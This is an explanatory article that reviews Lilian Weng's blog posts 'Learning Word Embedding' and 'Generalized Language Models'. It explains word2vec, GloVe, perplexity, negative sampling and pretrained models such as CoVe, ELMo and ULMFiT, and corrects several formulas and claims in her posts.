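# Lilian Weng's posts "Learning Word Embedding" (2017) and "Generalized Language Models" (2019)

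## The two posts and the ideas they assume

"Learning Word Embedding" and "Generalized Language Models" are long technical posts on Lil'Log, the personal blog of the machine-learning researcher Lilian Weng. Both concern a problem in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, which is how to turn words into numbers that a program can calculate with. The first post, published on 15 October 2017, covers methods that give every word one fixed list of numbers, especially word2vec and GloVe. The second, published on 31 January 2019, covers models such as BERT and the early GPT series, which researchers train once on a large body of text and then adapt to many tasks. Weng kept adding to the second post until November 2021.

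The field changed a lot in the fifteen months between the two posts. In 2017 word2vec was four years old and still the leading method; the survey *Word embeddings in 2017* opens by remarking that nobody had yet proposed anything to supersede it. In January 2019 Weng wrote about the "amazing progress" of 2018.

In OpenAI's 2022 interview *The power of continuous learning*, Weng recalled coming to deep learning fairly late and thinking of herself as a "newbie". She was drawn to the idea of training a model to learn an algorithm that a programmer would once have designed by hand. She started the blog in 2017 as a set of learning notes, at first for herself, because the papers had piled up and she could no longer keep them in order. She also believed that the best way to learn something is to make sure you can teach it correctly and clearly. She was surprised that the notes became popular with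 other researchers.

The posts suit readers who already know roughly what a neural network is and want the papers organized. Weng seldom explains the basics. In the 2019 post, she uses the abbreviation "LSTM" throughout without spelling it out. Most of the models in that post use a mechanism called attention, which she had covered in a separate post in June 2018.

Weng was on OpenAI's robotics team when she wrote the 2019 post, so it covers her own employer's language models alongside other people's. She later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Constantin reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026) that she returned to OpenAI in July 2026.

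### From words to numbers

A program first cuts text into tokens, the units it processes. "The kitten chased the moth" has five word tokens but only four different words, because "the" occurs twice. Tokens can also be smaller than words. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* gives the example of "going", which divides into "go" and "ing". Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that a program using word pieces can build any word, letter by letter if necessary, so it never encounters an unknown token. Weng uses whole words in the 2017 post, while most of the models in the 2019 post use pieces.

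The simplest way to turn a token into numbers is a one-hot vector, which has one place for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. If the vocabulary is "cat", "kitten", "invoice" and "milk", then "kitten" is (0, 1, 0, 0). One-hot vectors carry no information about meaning, so "kitten" is exactly as far from "cat" as it is from "invoice". In the 2017 post, Weng objects to their size, since a real vocabulary needs hundreds of thousands of places. Size is arguably the lesser problem, because a computer only needs to store the position of the 1.

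A word embedding is a much shorter list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a model learns from text. With only two numbers per word, "cat" might be (4, 3), "kitten" (3, 4) and "invoice" (4, −3). Training adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors, but a single number need not mean anything by itself. The embeddings form a table with one row per word, and multiplying a one-hot vector by the table picks out that word's row. With 100,000 words and 300 numbers for each, training has to find 30 million numbers.

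The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. All three example vectors have length 5, so the bottom line is 25 for every pair. For "cat" and "kitten", the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, which gives a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 7/25, or 0.28, for "cat" and "invoice", and 0 for "kitten" and "invoice". A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, as any two different one-hot vectors are.

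### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin give the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" or "clear" is a likely word and "refrigerator" is not. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

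One example uses queries that people put to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley. In these queries, a sentence starts with "I" with probability 0.25. "Want" follows "I" with probability 0.33, "English" follows "want" with probability 0.0011, "food" follows "English" with probability 0.5, and the sentence ends after "food" with probability 0.68. Multiplying these gives the probability of "I want English food", about 0.000031.

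This model uses only the previous word to predict the next one because its probabilities come from counting. Even the entire web is too small to provide useful counts for long stretches of text, since people keep writing new sentences.

A neural language model avoids the counting. As Hockenmaier's lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe, it takes the embeddings of the preceding words as input and outputs a score for every word in the vocabulary. Since similar words have similar embeddings, what the model learns from sentences about cats partly carries over to sentences about kittens, including ones that never occurred in training.

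The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function by the name of softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "the kitten drank the", and the only candidates are "milk", "water" and "invoice", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The denominator has one term for each word in the vocabulary, so with 100,000 words, each prediction requires summing 100,000 terms. Weng spends much of the 2017 post on ways to avoid that sum.

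The models in the 2019 post use one of two kinds of network between the embeddings and the softmax. The first, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads the tokens in order and updates a memory vector at each step. Learned gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add. To use the words on both sides of a position, researchers run one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left.

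Each position in a Transformer draws directly on other positions through attention, without a running memory. Attention is a weighted average whose weights come from a softmax over scores for how well two positions match. The original design pairs an encoder with a decoder. In the encoder, every position can draw on the whole input. The decoder produces output token by token, and each position can draw on earlier output but not on later output. Many later models keep only one half, which is why Weng uses the labels "encoder-only BERT" and "decoder-only GPT".

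Both kinds of network compute, for each position, a vector that depends on the surrounding words. An embedding table stores only one vector per word, so a word has the same vector in every sentence.

### Perplexity

Weng, in *Generalized Language Models*, measures a language model by its perplexity: "the smaller perplexity the better". To compute it, take a text that the model did not see in training, find the probability the model assigns to that text, invert it, and take the $N$th root, where $N$ is the number of tokens:

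$$\text{perplexity}=P(w_1,\dots,w_N)^{-1/N}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/N}$$

The root is needed to compare results on texts of different lengths, because a longer text is always less probable than its own beginning.

Suppose that at every step a model assigns probability 1/4 to each of four possible next words, and one of the four is always correct. Ten words together then have probability (1/4)¹⁰. The inverse is 4¹⁰, and its tenth root, the perplexity, is 4. So a perplexity of 4 means that the model has, in effect, narrowed the next word down to four equally likely candidates.

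The candidate words need not be equally likely. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language with three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and a test text that runs "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of about 1.89, although three words are still possible at every step. Perplexity on real text is far higher. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only the overall frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. The model that used the previous word to predict the next had a perplexity of 170, and the model that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109.

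Those figures show why a slip in Weng's formula matters. She introduces perplexity as a test of how well a model captures the distribution of words "conditioned on the context", but then multiplies plain probabilities $p(w_i)$ with no context in them. Read literally, that is the formula for the frequency-only model, which scored 962. She also starts from the entropy of a single distribution but arrives at a cross-entropy, which involves two distributions, one from the text (each of its $N$ words has weight $1/N$) and one from the model. The conditional version above is the one to use for calculating perplexity.

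Even correctly calculated perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, Jurafsky and Martin warn. Suppose two models both assign the word "going" a probability of 1/16. If one treats it as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into "go" and "ing" and assigns each piece a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4 for the same prediction. Perplexity is also not well defined for BERT, one of the models in the 2019 post, according to *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from the model distributor Hugging Face. BERT learns by recovering hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so there is no left-to-right chain of probabilities to multiply.

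A model with lower perplexity predicts text better, but it may not translate any better. Jurafsky and Martin advise confirming any gain on a real task, though they add that perplexity and task performance usually improve together. Researchers still rely on that link. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the results to inform shared safety standards. As a start, he published OpenAI's own measurements of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity on that sample has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

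### Training once, using the result again

Next-word prediction has a great practical advantage in that nobody has to label the training text, because the right answer is the word that actually comes next. Training a model to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, by contrast, requires somebody to read and label the reviews.

Sorting the reviews is an example of a downstream task, the task a user wants done. Suppose a company has 2,000 labelled reviews. That is far too few to teach a model English, but it may be enough to teach a model that already knows a good deal of English to tell praise from complaint. So the company starts with a language model that somebody has trained on general text, such as all of Wikipedia. This general training is called pre-training. The company then adds a small output layer with two scores, favourable and unfavourable, and continues training on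 its reviews, which slightly changes the numbers inside the model. This step is called fine-tuning. Alternatively, the company can leave the pre-trained vectors unchanged and feed them into a separate model that it builds for reviews, which is called feature-based use.

Weng compares pre-training language models to computer vision, where researchers had long pre-trained their models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. She thinks language has an advantage, since pre-training on text needs no labels and can grow "up to our very limit". The analogy was already somewhat weak, as she concedes in a note, because a 2018 study by He and colleagues had found that pre-training might be unnecessary for image segmentation, the task of marking out the objects in a picture.

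The two posts differ most in how much of a pre-trained model researchers reuse for the downstream task. In 2017, they reused the table of word vectors and trained everything above it from scratch. With the models that Weng found most exciting in 2019, they reused nearly the whole network. Both posts are therefore about what a model learns from unlabelled text and how much of that a researcher can reuse.

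## One fixed vector for each word

Weng sorts methods for learning word embeddings into two groups. Count-based methods tally how often words occur near each other in the whole corpus (the training text), then compress the resulting table into short vectors. Context-based methods go through the text position by position and train a model to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Both assume that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings.

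Weng mistakenly files "neural probabilistic language models" under count-based methods. The name comes from a 2003 paper by Bengio and colleagues, whose network learns word vectors by predicting the next word. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, group this network with the methods that predict within a window of text. Word2vec is a simplified descendant of it. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, observed that most of the computation in such networks happens in the hidden layer between the embeddings and the output, so they removed that layer to train on far more text.

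### Skip-gram and CBOW

Word2vec has two versions. Weng writes mostly about skip-gram, which predicts the neighbours of a given word. Her example is Ned Stark's line "The man who passes the sentence should swing the sword." A five-word window slides along the sentence, with the target word in the middle and two context words on each side. When the target is "swing", the window yields four training pairs: (swing, sentence), (swing, should), (swing, the) and (swing, sword). The whole sentence yields 34 pairs rather than 40, because words near either end have fewer neighbours.

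The model consists of two tables. The embedding table $W$ has one row for each of the $V$ words in the vocabulary. $W'$ has one column for each word, a second vector that the model uses when the word serves as context. For the pair (swing, sword), the model takes the row for "swing" from $W$ and computes its dot product with every column of $W'$. Softmax turns the resulting $V$ scores into probabilities. Training compares these with the correct answer, a one-hot vector for "sword", and adjusts both tables to make "sword" more probable. (Weng mistakenly writes that the multiplication produces the one-hot vector.) Two words that share many neighbours have to score highly against the same columns of $W'$, so their rows in $W$ become similar. Users normally keep $W$ and discard $W'$.

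Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) works in the opposite direction, averaging the rows for "sentence", "should", "the" and "sword" and predicting "swing" from the average. It makes one prediction per position instead of four, so it trains faster.

Weng reports that "some people believe" CBOW is better for small datasets, because averaging smooths over much of the detail, but the original results don't support that belief. Mikolov and colleagues tested their vectors on analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", which a program answers by finding the word vector nearest to Greece − Athens + Oslo. After training on 783 million words, CBOW scored 36.1% and skip-gram scored 53.3%. On 6 billion words the scores were 63.7% and 65.6%, so CBOW was further behind on the smaller corpus. The comparison is imperfect because the vectors also grew from 300 numbers to 1,000, and 783 million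 words is not a small dataset. Still, a teaching exercise in *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025) also favoured skip-gram for rarer words such as "pulsar", and in a small corpus almost every word has few examples.

### Avoiding the sum over the vocabulary

Write $v_I$ for the input word's row of $W$ and $v'_w$ for the column of $W'$ that belongs to word $w$. The full softmax gives the output word $O$ the probability

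$$p(O\mid I)=\frac{e^{v'_O\cdot v_I}}{\sum_{w=1}^{V}e^{v'_w\cdot v_I}}$$

Softmax takes a lot of computation for a vocabulary of 100,000 words because of the sum in its denominator. Cross-entropy, one of Weng's ways around this sum, isn't really an alternative. With one correct answer, it is just $-\log p(O\mid I)$, where $p$ is the same softmax with the same sum. Weng, however, introduces it as an approach that "completely steers away from the softmax framework".

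Hierarchical softmax, which Morin and Bengio proposed in 2005, does remove the sum. It arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree and gives every fork $n$ a vector $v'_n$. At each fork, the probability of turning left is $\sigma(v'_n\cdot v_I)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability of turning right is $\sigma(-v'_n\cdot v_I)$, and the two add up to 1. The probability of a word is the product of the turns that lead to it:

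$$p(O\mid I)=\prod_{n\,\in\,\text{path to }O}\sigma(\pm v'_n\cdot v_I)$$

The sign is plus for a left turn and minus for a right turn. A balanced tree with 100,000 leaves is about 17 forks deep, since $2^{17}$ is 131,072, so the model makes about 17 two-way decisions. The probabilities of all the words still add up to 1.

Noise contrastive estimation (NCE), which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, changes the question. For each real context word, the program draws $k$ noise words from a distribution $q$, and the model has to tell the real word from the noise. The probability that a word $w$ is the real one is

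$$P(\text{real}\mid w,I)=\frac{p(w\mid I)}{p(w\mid I)+k\,q(w)}$$

Suppose the model gives "sword" a probability of 0.01 near "swing", the noise distribution gives it 0.001, and there are five noise words. Then the result is 0.01/0.015, or about 0.67. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, rewards a high value for the real word and low values for the noise words $w_1,\dots,w_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}=-\log P(\text{real}\mid O,I)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\bigl(1-P(\text{real}\mid w_i,I)\bigr)$$

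The term $p(w\mid I)$ still contains the softmax's sum. In practice, researchers assume that the sum is about 1 and replace $p(w\mid I)$ with $e^{s}$, where $s=v'_w\cdot v_I$ is the score. The probability that $w$ is real then simplifies to $\sigma(s-\log kq(w))$.

Negative sampling drops the correction $\log kq(w)$ and uses $\sigma(s)$ alone. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, reasoned that they wanted good vectors and had no use for accurate probabilities. Their loss is

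$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NEG}}=-\log\sigma(v'_O\cdot v_I)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-v'_{w_i}\cdot v_I)$$

With five noise words, the model computes six scores instead of 100,000. The table shows these amounts of computation alongside the results that Mikolov and colleagues measured on a billion words of news, with a vocabulary of 692,000.

| Method | Scores per pair (100,000 words) | Training time | Analogies correct |
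|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 100,000 | not measured | not measured |
| Hierarchical softmax | about 17 | 41 minutes | 47% |
| NCE, 5 noise words | 6 | 38 minutes | 53% |
| Negative sampling, 5 noise words | 6 | 38 minutes | 59% |

The times are closer than you'd expect from the counts, presumably because the researchers built their tree so that common words had short paths. In a separate test on phrases such as "Boston Bruins", hierarchical softmax did better than negative sampling once the researchers had removed some occurrences of the most frequent words.

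Without the correction, the scores no longer give the probability of a context word. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) treats negative sampling as ordinary NCE applied instead to the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance. To recover the probabilities, one has to multiply by the noise distribution, as *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) does when it applies word2vec-style vectors to scientific papers.

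Weng leaves out word2vec's noise distribution, which is proportional to word frequency raised to the power 3/4. If one word is 10,000 times as common as another, the program draws it only 1,000 times as often. Mikolov and colleagues found that this worked significantly better than plain frequency or equal chances on every task they tried.

### Which pairs the model trains on

Word2vec also gives nearby words more weight, by drawing the window size at random for each target. If every size from 1 to a maximum of $s$ is equally likely, a word at distance $d$ from the target has a $(s-d+1)/s$ chance of inclusion, because the size must be at least $d$. Weng incorrectly gives this chance as $1/d$. For $s=5$, the correct chances at distances 1 to 5 are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, whereas Weng's rule gives 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from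 Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) describe both rules and attribute $1/d$ to GloVe, so Weng may have mixed up the two programs.

Very common words such as "the" occur near almost everything, so pairs that contain them teach the model little. Word2vec therefore discards each occurrence of a word with probability

$$1-\sqrt{t/f}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of the corpus and $t$ is a threshold. For a word that makes up 1% of the text, with $t=0.00001$, the fraction $t/f$ is 0.001 and its square root is about 0.03, so the program drops about 97% of the occurrences. In a billion-word corpus, 10 million occurrences shrink to roughly 316,000. Words with a share below $t$ lose nothing. The released program uses a slightly different formula, which *Improving Word Representations* (2019) gives, but it also drops about 97% in this example. With five noise words, subsampling cut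 the training time of Mikolov and colleagues from 38 minutes to 14, and accuracy rose by a point.

### GloVe

GloVe, short for "global vectors", starts from counts. Let $X_{ik}$ be the number of times word $k$ occurs near word $i$, let $X_i$ be the total for word $i$, and let $P_{ik}=X_{ik}/X_i$. Pennington and colleagues compare the neighbours of "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion tokens:

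| Neighbour $k$ | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P(k\mid\text{ice})$ | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| $P(k\mid\text{steam})$ | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

"Water" is common near both "ice" and "steam", and "fashion" is rare near both. Neither helps to tell "ice" from "steam", so both ratios are close to 1. The ratio is large for "solid" and small for "gas". The ratios therefore separate "ice" from "steam" better than the raw probabilities do.

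The researchers therefore look for vectors from which some function $F$ can recover the ratios. The natural way to compare two vectors is to subtract them, and a dot product with the neighbour's context vector $\tilde w_k$ turns the difference into a single number:

$$F\bigl((w_i-w_j)\cdot\tilde w_k\bigr)=\frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}}$$

$F$ has to turn the subtraction on the left side into the division on the right. The exponential function does that, since $e^{a-b}=e^a/e^b$, so $w_i\cdot\tilde w_k=\log P_{ik}=\log X_{ik}-\log X_i$. The vector for "ice" minus the vector for "steam" should have a dot product of about 2.2 with "solid", −2.5 with "gas" and almost 0 with "fashion".

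The term $\log X_i$ does not depend on the neighbour, so a learned constant $b_i$ can take its place. A matching constant $\tilde b_k$ for the neighbour makes the formula symmetric, as it should be, because if "ice" is near "solid" then "solid" is near "ice". Training minimizes the squared error over all pairs of words, with a weight $f$ on each:

$$J=\sum_{i,k}f(X_{ik})\bigl(w_i\cdot\tilde w_k+b_i+\tilde b_k-\log X_{ik}\bigr)^2,\qquad f(x)=\min\bigl(1,(x/100)^{3/4}\bigr)$$

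A pair of words that occurs together once gets a weight of 0.03, and a pair that occurs together 100 times or more gets the full weight of 1. Pairs that never occur together make up 75% to 95% of the table, and they get a weight of 0, so the program can skip them.

### Counting against predicting

Weng's reference list includes *Don't count, predict!* (2014), in which Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski found word2vec consistently better than traditional count-based methods on many tests of word similarity. The list omits two replies, both available by 2017.

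In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg showed that skip-gram with negative sampling is itself a way of compressing a table of counts. Take a word $w$ and a context word $c$. During training, the model meets them together as a real pair $\#(w,c)$ times. It also meets them as a noise pair, about $k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times, where $|D|$ is the total number of real pairs. The best value for $\sigma(s)$ is the real share of these meetings, which makes $e^{s}$ the number of real meetings divided by the number of noise meetings. Taking logarithms gives

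$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first term is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists had used for decades to measure how strongly two words go together. Suppose a corpus has a million pairs, with "kitten" as the target in 1,000 and "milk" as the context in 2,000. By chance, they would appear together twice. If they appear together 40 times, the ratio of actual to expected pairs is 20 and the PMI is about 3.0. With five noise words, skip-gram training pushes the dot product toward 3.0 − 1.6, or 1.4.

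This holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table, which in practice they never are. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) shows that word2vec instead approximates the table, weighting each pair by how often it appears in training, as either a real pair or a noise pair. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained word2vec on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia and got 68.0% of the analogies right, but only 8.4% when they compressed the PMI table directly by ordinary least squares. The PMI of two words that never occur together is minus infinity, so rare pairs dominate the least-squares fit.

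Karkada and colleagues then replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation that they could solve on paper. Its solution compresses a different table:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together, as a share of all pairs, and $P_iP_j$ is the share expected by chance. The entries run from −2, for words that never occur together, to just under 2. The entry for "kitten" and "milk" is 1.8. Compressing this table directly gave 66.3% on the analogies, close to word2vec's score. The mathematics also describes how the vectors spread into one new direction at a time during training, starting with the strongest pattern in the counts. On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The theory assumes a single table in place of $W$ and $W'$ and a convenient weighting of the pairs,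 and the researchers did not test GloVe. Even so, these results are strong evidence that the right table of counts contains nearly everything word2vec learns by predicting.

The other reply is about tuning. Word2vec's random windows, subsampling and 3/4 power are separate from its model, so Levy and colleagues applied the same tricks to count-based methods. They built 672 sets of vectors and ran them on eight tests. With windows of two or five words on each side, compressed count tables scored slightly higher on average than skip-gram on word similarity. Skip-gram kept a clear lead only on a set of grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". They concluded that Baroni and colleagues had compared a tuned word2vec with untuned alternatives. Skip-gram also beat GloVe on every task, the reverse of what Pennington and colleagues had reported. Levy and colleagues caution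 that other data or settings might change the ranking.

Prediction did have a practical advantage. On a corpus of 10.5 billion words, skip-gram took about half a day per run, while the count-based methods used too much memory to run properly. Weng's two groups therefore differ more in how they work and how much time and memory they need than in what they can learn from a text.

### The *Game of Thrones* experiment

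Weng ends the 2017 post by training word2vec on the five *A Song of Ice and Fire* novels and listing, without comment, the ten nearest neighbours of "king" and "queen". The neighbours of "king" look reasonable, with cosine similarities that fall from 0.90 for "kings" to 0.68 for "stannis". The list for "queen" is odd. It begins with "cersei", who is a queen, but also includes "uncle", "varys" and "ned". All ten of its scores lie between 0.915 and 0.943, differences too small to show much about which word is closest. For comparison, in *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities*, which uses a larger corpus, the five nearest neighbours of "physics" score between 0.83 and 0.76.

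The most likely explanation is that the vectors are poorly separated, so that "queen" is close to many words. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, vectors spread into one direction at a time. If so, a short training run on little text may leave them crowded into a few directions. Weng could have checked by measuring the similarity of randomly chosen words, or by training again from a different random start. Her settings may also have contributed. She explains skip-gram at length, but her code doesn't specify a model, so gensim, the library she uses, defaults to CBOW. The code also discards every line of the novels that contains only one usable sentence, which probably removes a lot of dialogue.

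The code fails if run today as written. It is written for Python 2, in which `map` and `filter` return lists and ordinary strings have a `decode` method. It uses the regular-expression module, `re`, without importing it. It also sets the vector length with `size`, which gensim has since renamed `vector_size`.

### Where fixed vectors are still useful

Static vectors, which stay the same in every sentence, are no longer the strongest way to represent text, but they need very little computation. *StaRSE* (2026), which builds compact vectors for Russian sentences, notes that they remain attractive where memory or hardware is limited. Developers now often extract them from larger models. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) describes Model2Vec, which passes a whole vocabulary through a modern text model, compresses the results and stores them, for a 500-fold gain in speed. Stanford NLP, the group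 behind GloVe, released new GloVe vectors in July 2025, including a set trained on 220 billion tokens.

Researchers also use static vectors as a control, because they contain only information about the words that usually appear near a given word. Several studies had found that a simple formula can read facts such as a city's coordinates from the internal activity of a large language model, and many people took this as a sign that the model contains a picture of the world. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated four such studies with static vectors and recovered much of the same information. The vectors accounted for between 42% and 59% of the variation in places' coordinates and in people's years of death. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) chose GloVe because shuffling a text doesn't change any word's vector, so any change in the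 measurements must come from the word order.

Large language models still contain a table like $W$. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) examines how much of a word's meaning that table holds before the rest of the network processes the word's context.

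## From vectors in context to reusable models

Near the start of the 2019 post, Weng gives two sentences, "I am eating an apple" and "I have an Apple phone". A static embedding assigns the word the same vector in both, so it cannot separate the fruit from the company. This example works only in lower case, because an embedding table that keeps capitals has separate rows for "apple" and "Apple". GloVe has such a table. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) lists "Play" among the GloVe neighbours of "play".

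By spring 2019 the post covered seven methods, and most of them remove a limitation of an earlier one. CoVe computes a contextual vector from the whole sentence but needs translated text for training. ELMo needs only plain text, but researchers still have to build a separate model for each task. ULMFiT and GPT reuse the whole pre-trained network. GPT uses only the words to the left of a position, BERT uses the words on both sides, and GPT-2 performs tasks without fine-tuning. This order follows the argument more closely than the publication dates, since ULMFiT came out a month before ELMo.

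The spring version ends with a table that classifies the methods in two ways. A method is feature-based if the pre-trained network only supplies vectors to a separate model, and model-based if the pre-trained network becomes the model for the task. The downstream model is task-specific if researchers design a different network for each task, and task-agnostic if they use the same design for every task, adding at most a small output layer.

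| Method | Pre-trained network | Pre-training | Use | Downstream model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | LSTM translation model | labelled data | feature-based | task-specific |
| ELMo | LSTMs in two directions | unlabelled text | feature-based | task-specific |
| Cross-View Training | LSTMs in two directions | both | model-based | either |
| ULMFiT | LSTM | unlabelled text | model-based | task-agnostic |
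| GPT | Transformer decoder | unlabelled text | model-based | task-agnostic |
| BERT | Transformer encoder | unlabelled text | model-based | task-agnostic |
| GPT-2 | Transformer decoder | unlabelled text | model-based | task-agnostic |

"Task-agnostic" describes only a model's design. A company that fine-tunes BERT for both film reviews and question answering has two copies with different parameters throughout. Only GPT-2 handles different tasks with the same parameters. Another column in Weng's table wrongly lists layers to fine-tune for GPT-2, although she correctly writes in the text that it needs no fine-tuning.

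### CoVe and ELMo

*Learned in Translation* (McCann, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) reuses the encoder of a system that translates English into German. The encoder, a two-layer LSTM that runs in both directions, takes the GloVe vectors of an English sentence and produces a 600-number vector for each word, called the CoVe vector. After training, the researchers discarded the decoder, froze the encoder and appended each word's CoVe vector to its 300-number GloVe vector. The CoVe vector for "apple" in "I have an apple phone" depends on "phone" as well as on "I have an".

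The researchers tested CoVe on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are passages in Wikipedia paragraphs. The F1 score measures the overlap in words between the predicted answer and the correct one. With GloVe alone, their model scored 76.0 on the validation questions. Adding CoVe raised the score to 76.5 when the encoder had trained on 30,000 pairs of translated sentences, 77.1 with 210,000 pairs and 79.5 with 7 million. On film reviews, adding CoVe from the encoder trained on 30,000 pairs lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 90.6%. These results support Weng's objection that the supply of translations limits CoVe.

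ELMo replaces translation with language modelling. Peters and colleagues trained one stack of LSTMs to predict the next word and another to predict the previous word, on about 30 million sentences. Each stack has two layers. Together with the input layer, which represents the word without its context, that makes three vectors for each token, and ELMo adds them up:

$$\text{ELMo}_k=\gamma\sum_{j=0}^{2}s_j\,h_{k,j}$$

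Here $h_{k,j}$ is the vector for token $k$ at layer $j$, with both directions joined end to end. The weights $s_j$ come from a softmax, and $\gamma$ scales the result. The downstream model learns the weights and $\gamma$ for its own task while the LSTMs stay frozen. Weng's formula mistakenly indexes the weights by token instead of by layer, which would give each position in the sentence a different weight.

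Adding ELMo to an existing question-answering model raised its F1 on the SQuAD test set from 81.1 to 85.8. Little of the gain came from the weighted sum of layers. On the development set, the model scored 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with the top layer alone, 85.0 with a plain average of the layers and 85.2 with learned weights. Weng emphasizes that lower layers hold more grammar and higher layers more meaning. The measured differences are in that direction but small. The first layer identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, against 96.8% for the second. In choosing the right sense of a word, the second layer scored 69.0 and the first 67.4.

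ELMo also reduces the amount of labelled data a model needs. On a task that amounts to working out who did what to whom, a model with ELMo did about as well with 1% of the training examples as the same model without it did with 10%. But researchers still had to design that model and train it from scratch.

*Semi-Supervised Sequence Modeling with Cross-View Training* (2018) combines pre-training and task training in one process that alternates between labelled and unlabelled text. On unlabelled text, small auxiliary predictors that receive only part of the sentence learn to match the output of the main predictor, which receives the whole sentence.

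### ULMFiT and GPT

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pre-trained a language model and then fine-tuned it for a task three years before ULMFiT, which Weng writes "first explored" this approach. They trained an LSTM language model on film reviews, used all its parameters as the starting point for a classifier, and continued training on labelled reviews. The error on 25,000 test reviews fell from 13.50% to 7.64%, according to their results table (their text gives 8.98%). *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) likewise started both halves of an encoder–decoder model from language models. Howard and Ruder (2018), who introduced ULMFiT in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, credit Dai and Le with the idea.

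Howard and Ruder's own contribution was to pre-train on general text and to fine-tune more carefully. ULMFiT has three stages:

1. An LSTM language model trains on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. It continues to predict the next word, now on text from the task, such as film reviews without their labels.
3. The researchers add two new layers and train the model on the labels.

In the later stages, training on a few thousand examples can overwrite what the model learned from Wikipedia. Howard and Ruder therefore made smaller adjustments to the lower layers, which hold more general information. They chose a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for the last layer and divided it by 2.6 for each layer below. A rate of 0.01 at the top becomes 0.0038 one layer down and 0.0015 below that. Weng mistakenly assigns the base rate to the first layer. In the third stage, Howard and Ruder also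 unfroze the network gradually, training only the last layer during the first pass through the data and adding one lower layer with each further pass. Finally, they raised the learning rate quickly over the first tenth of training and then lowered it slowly.

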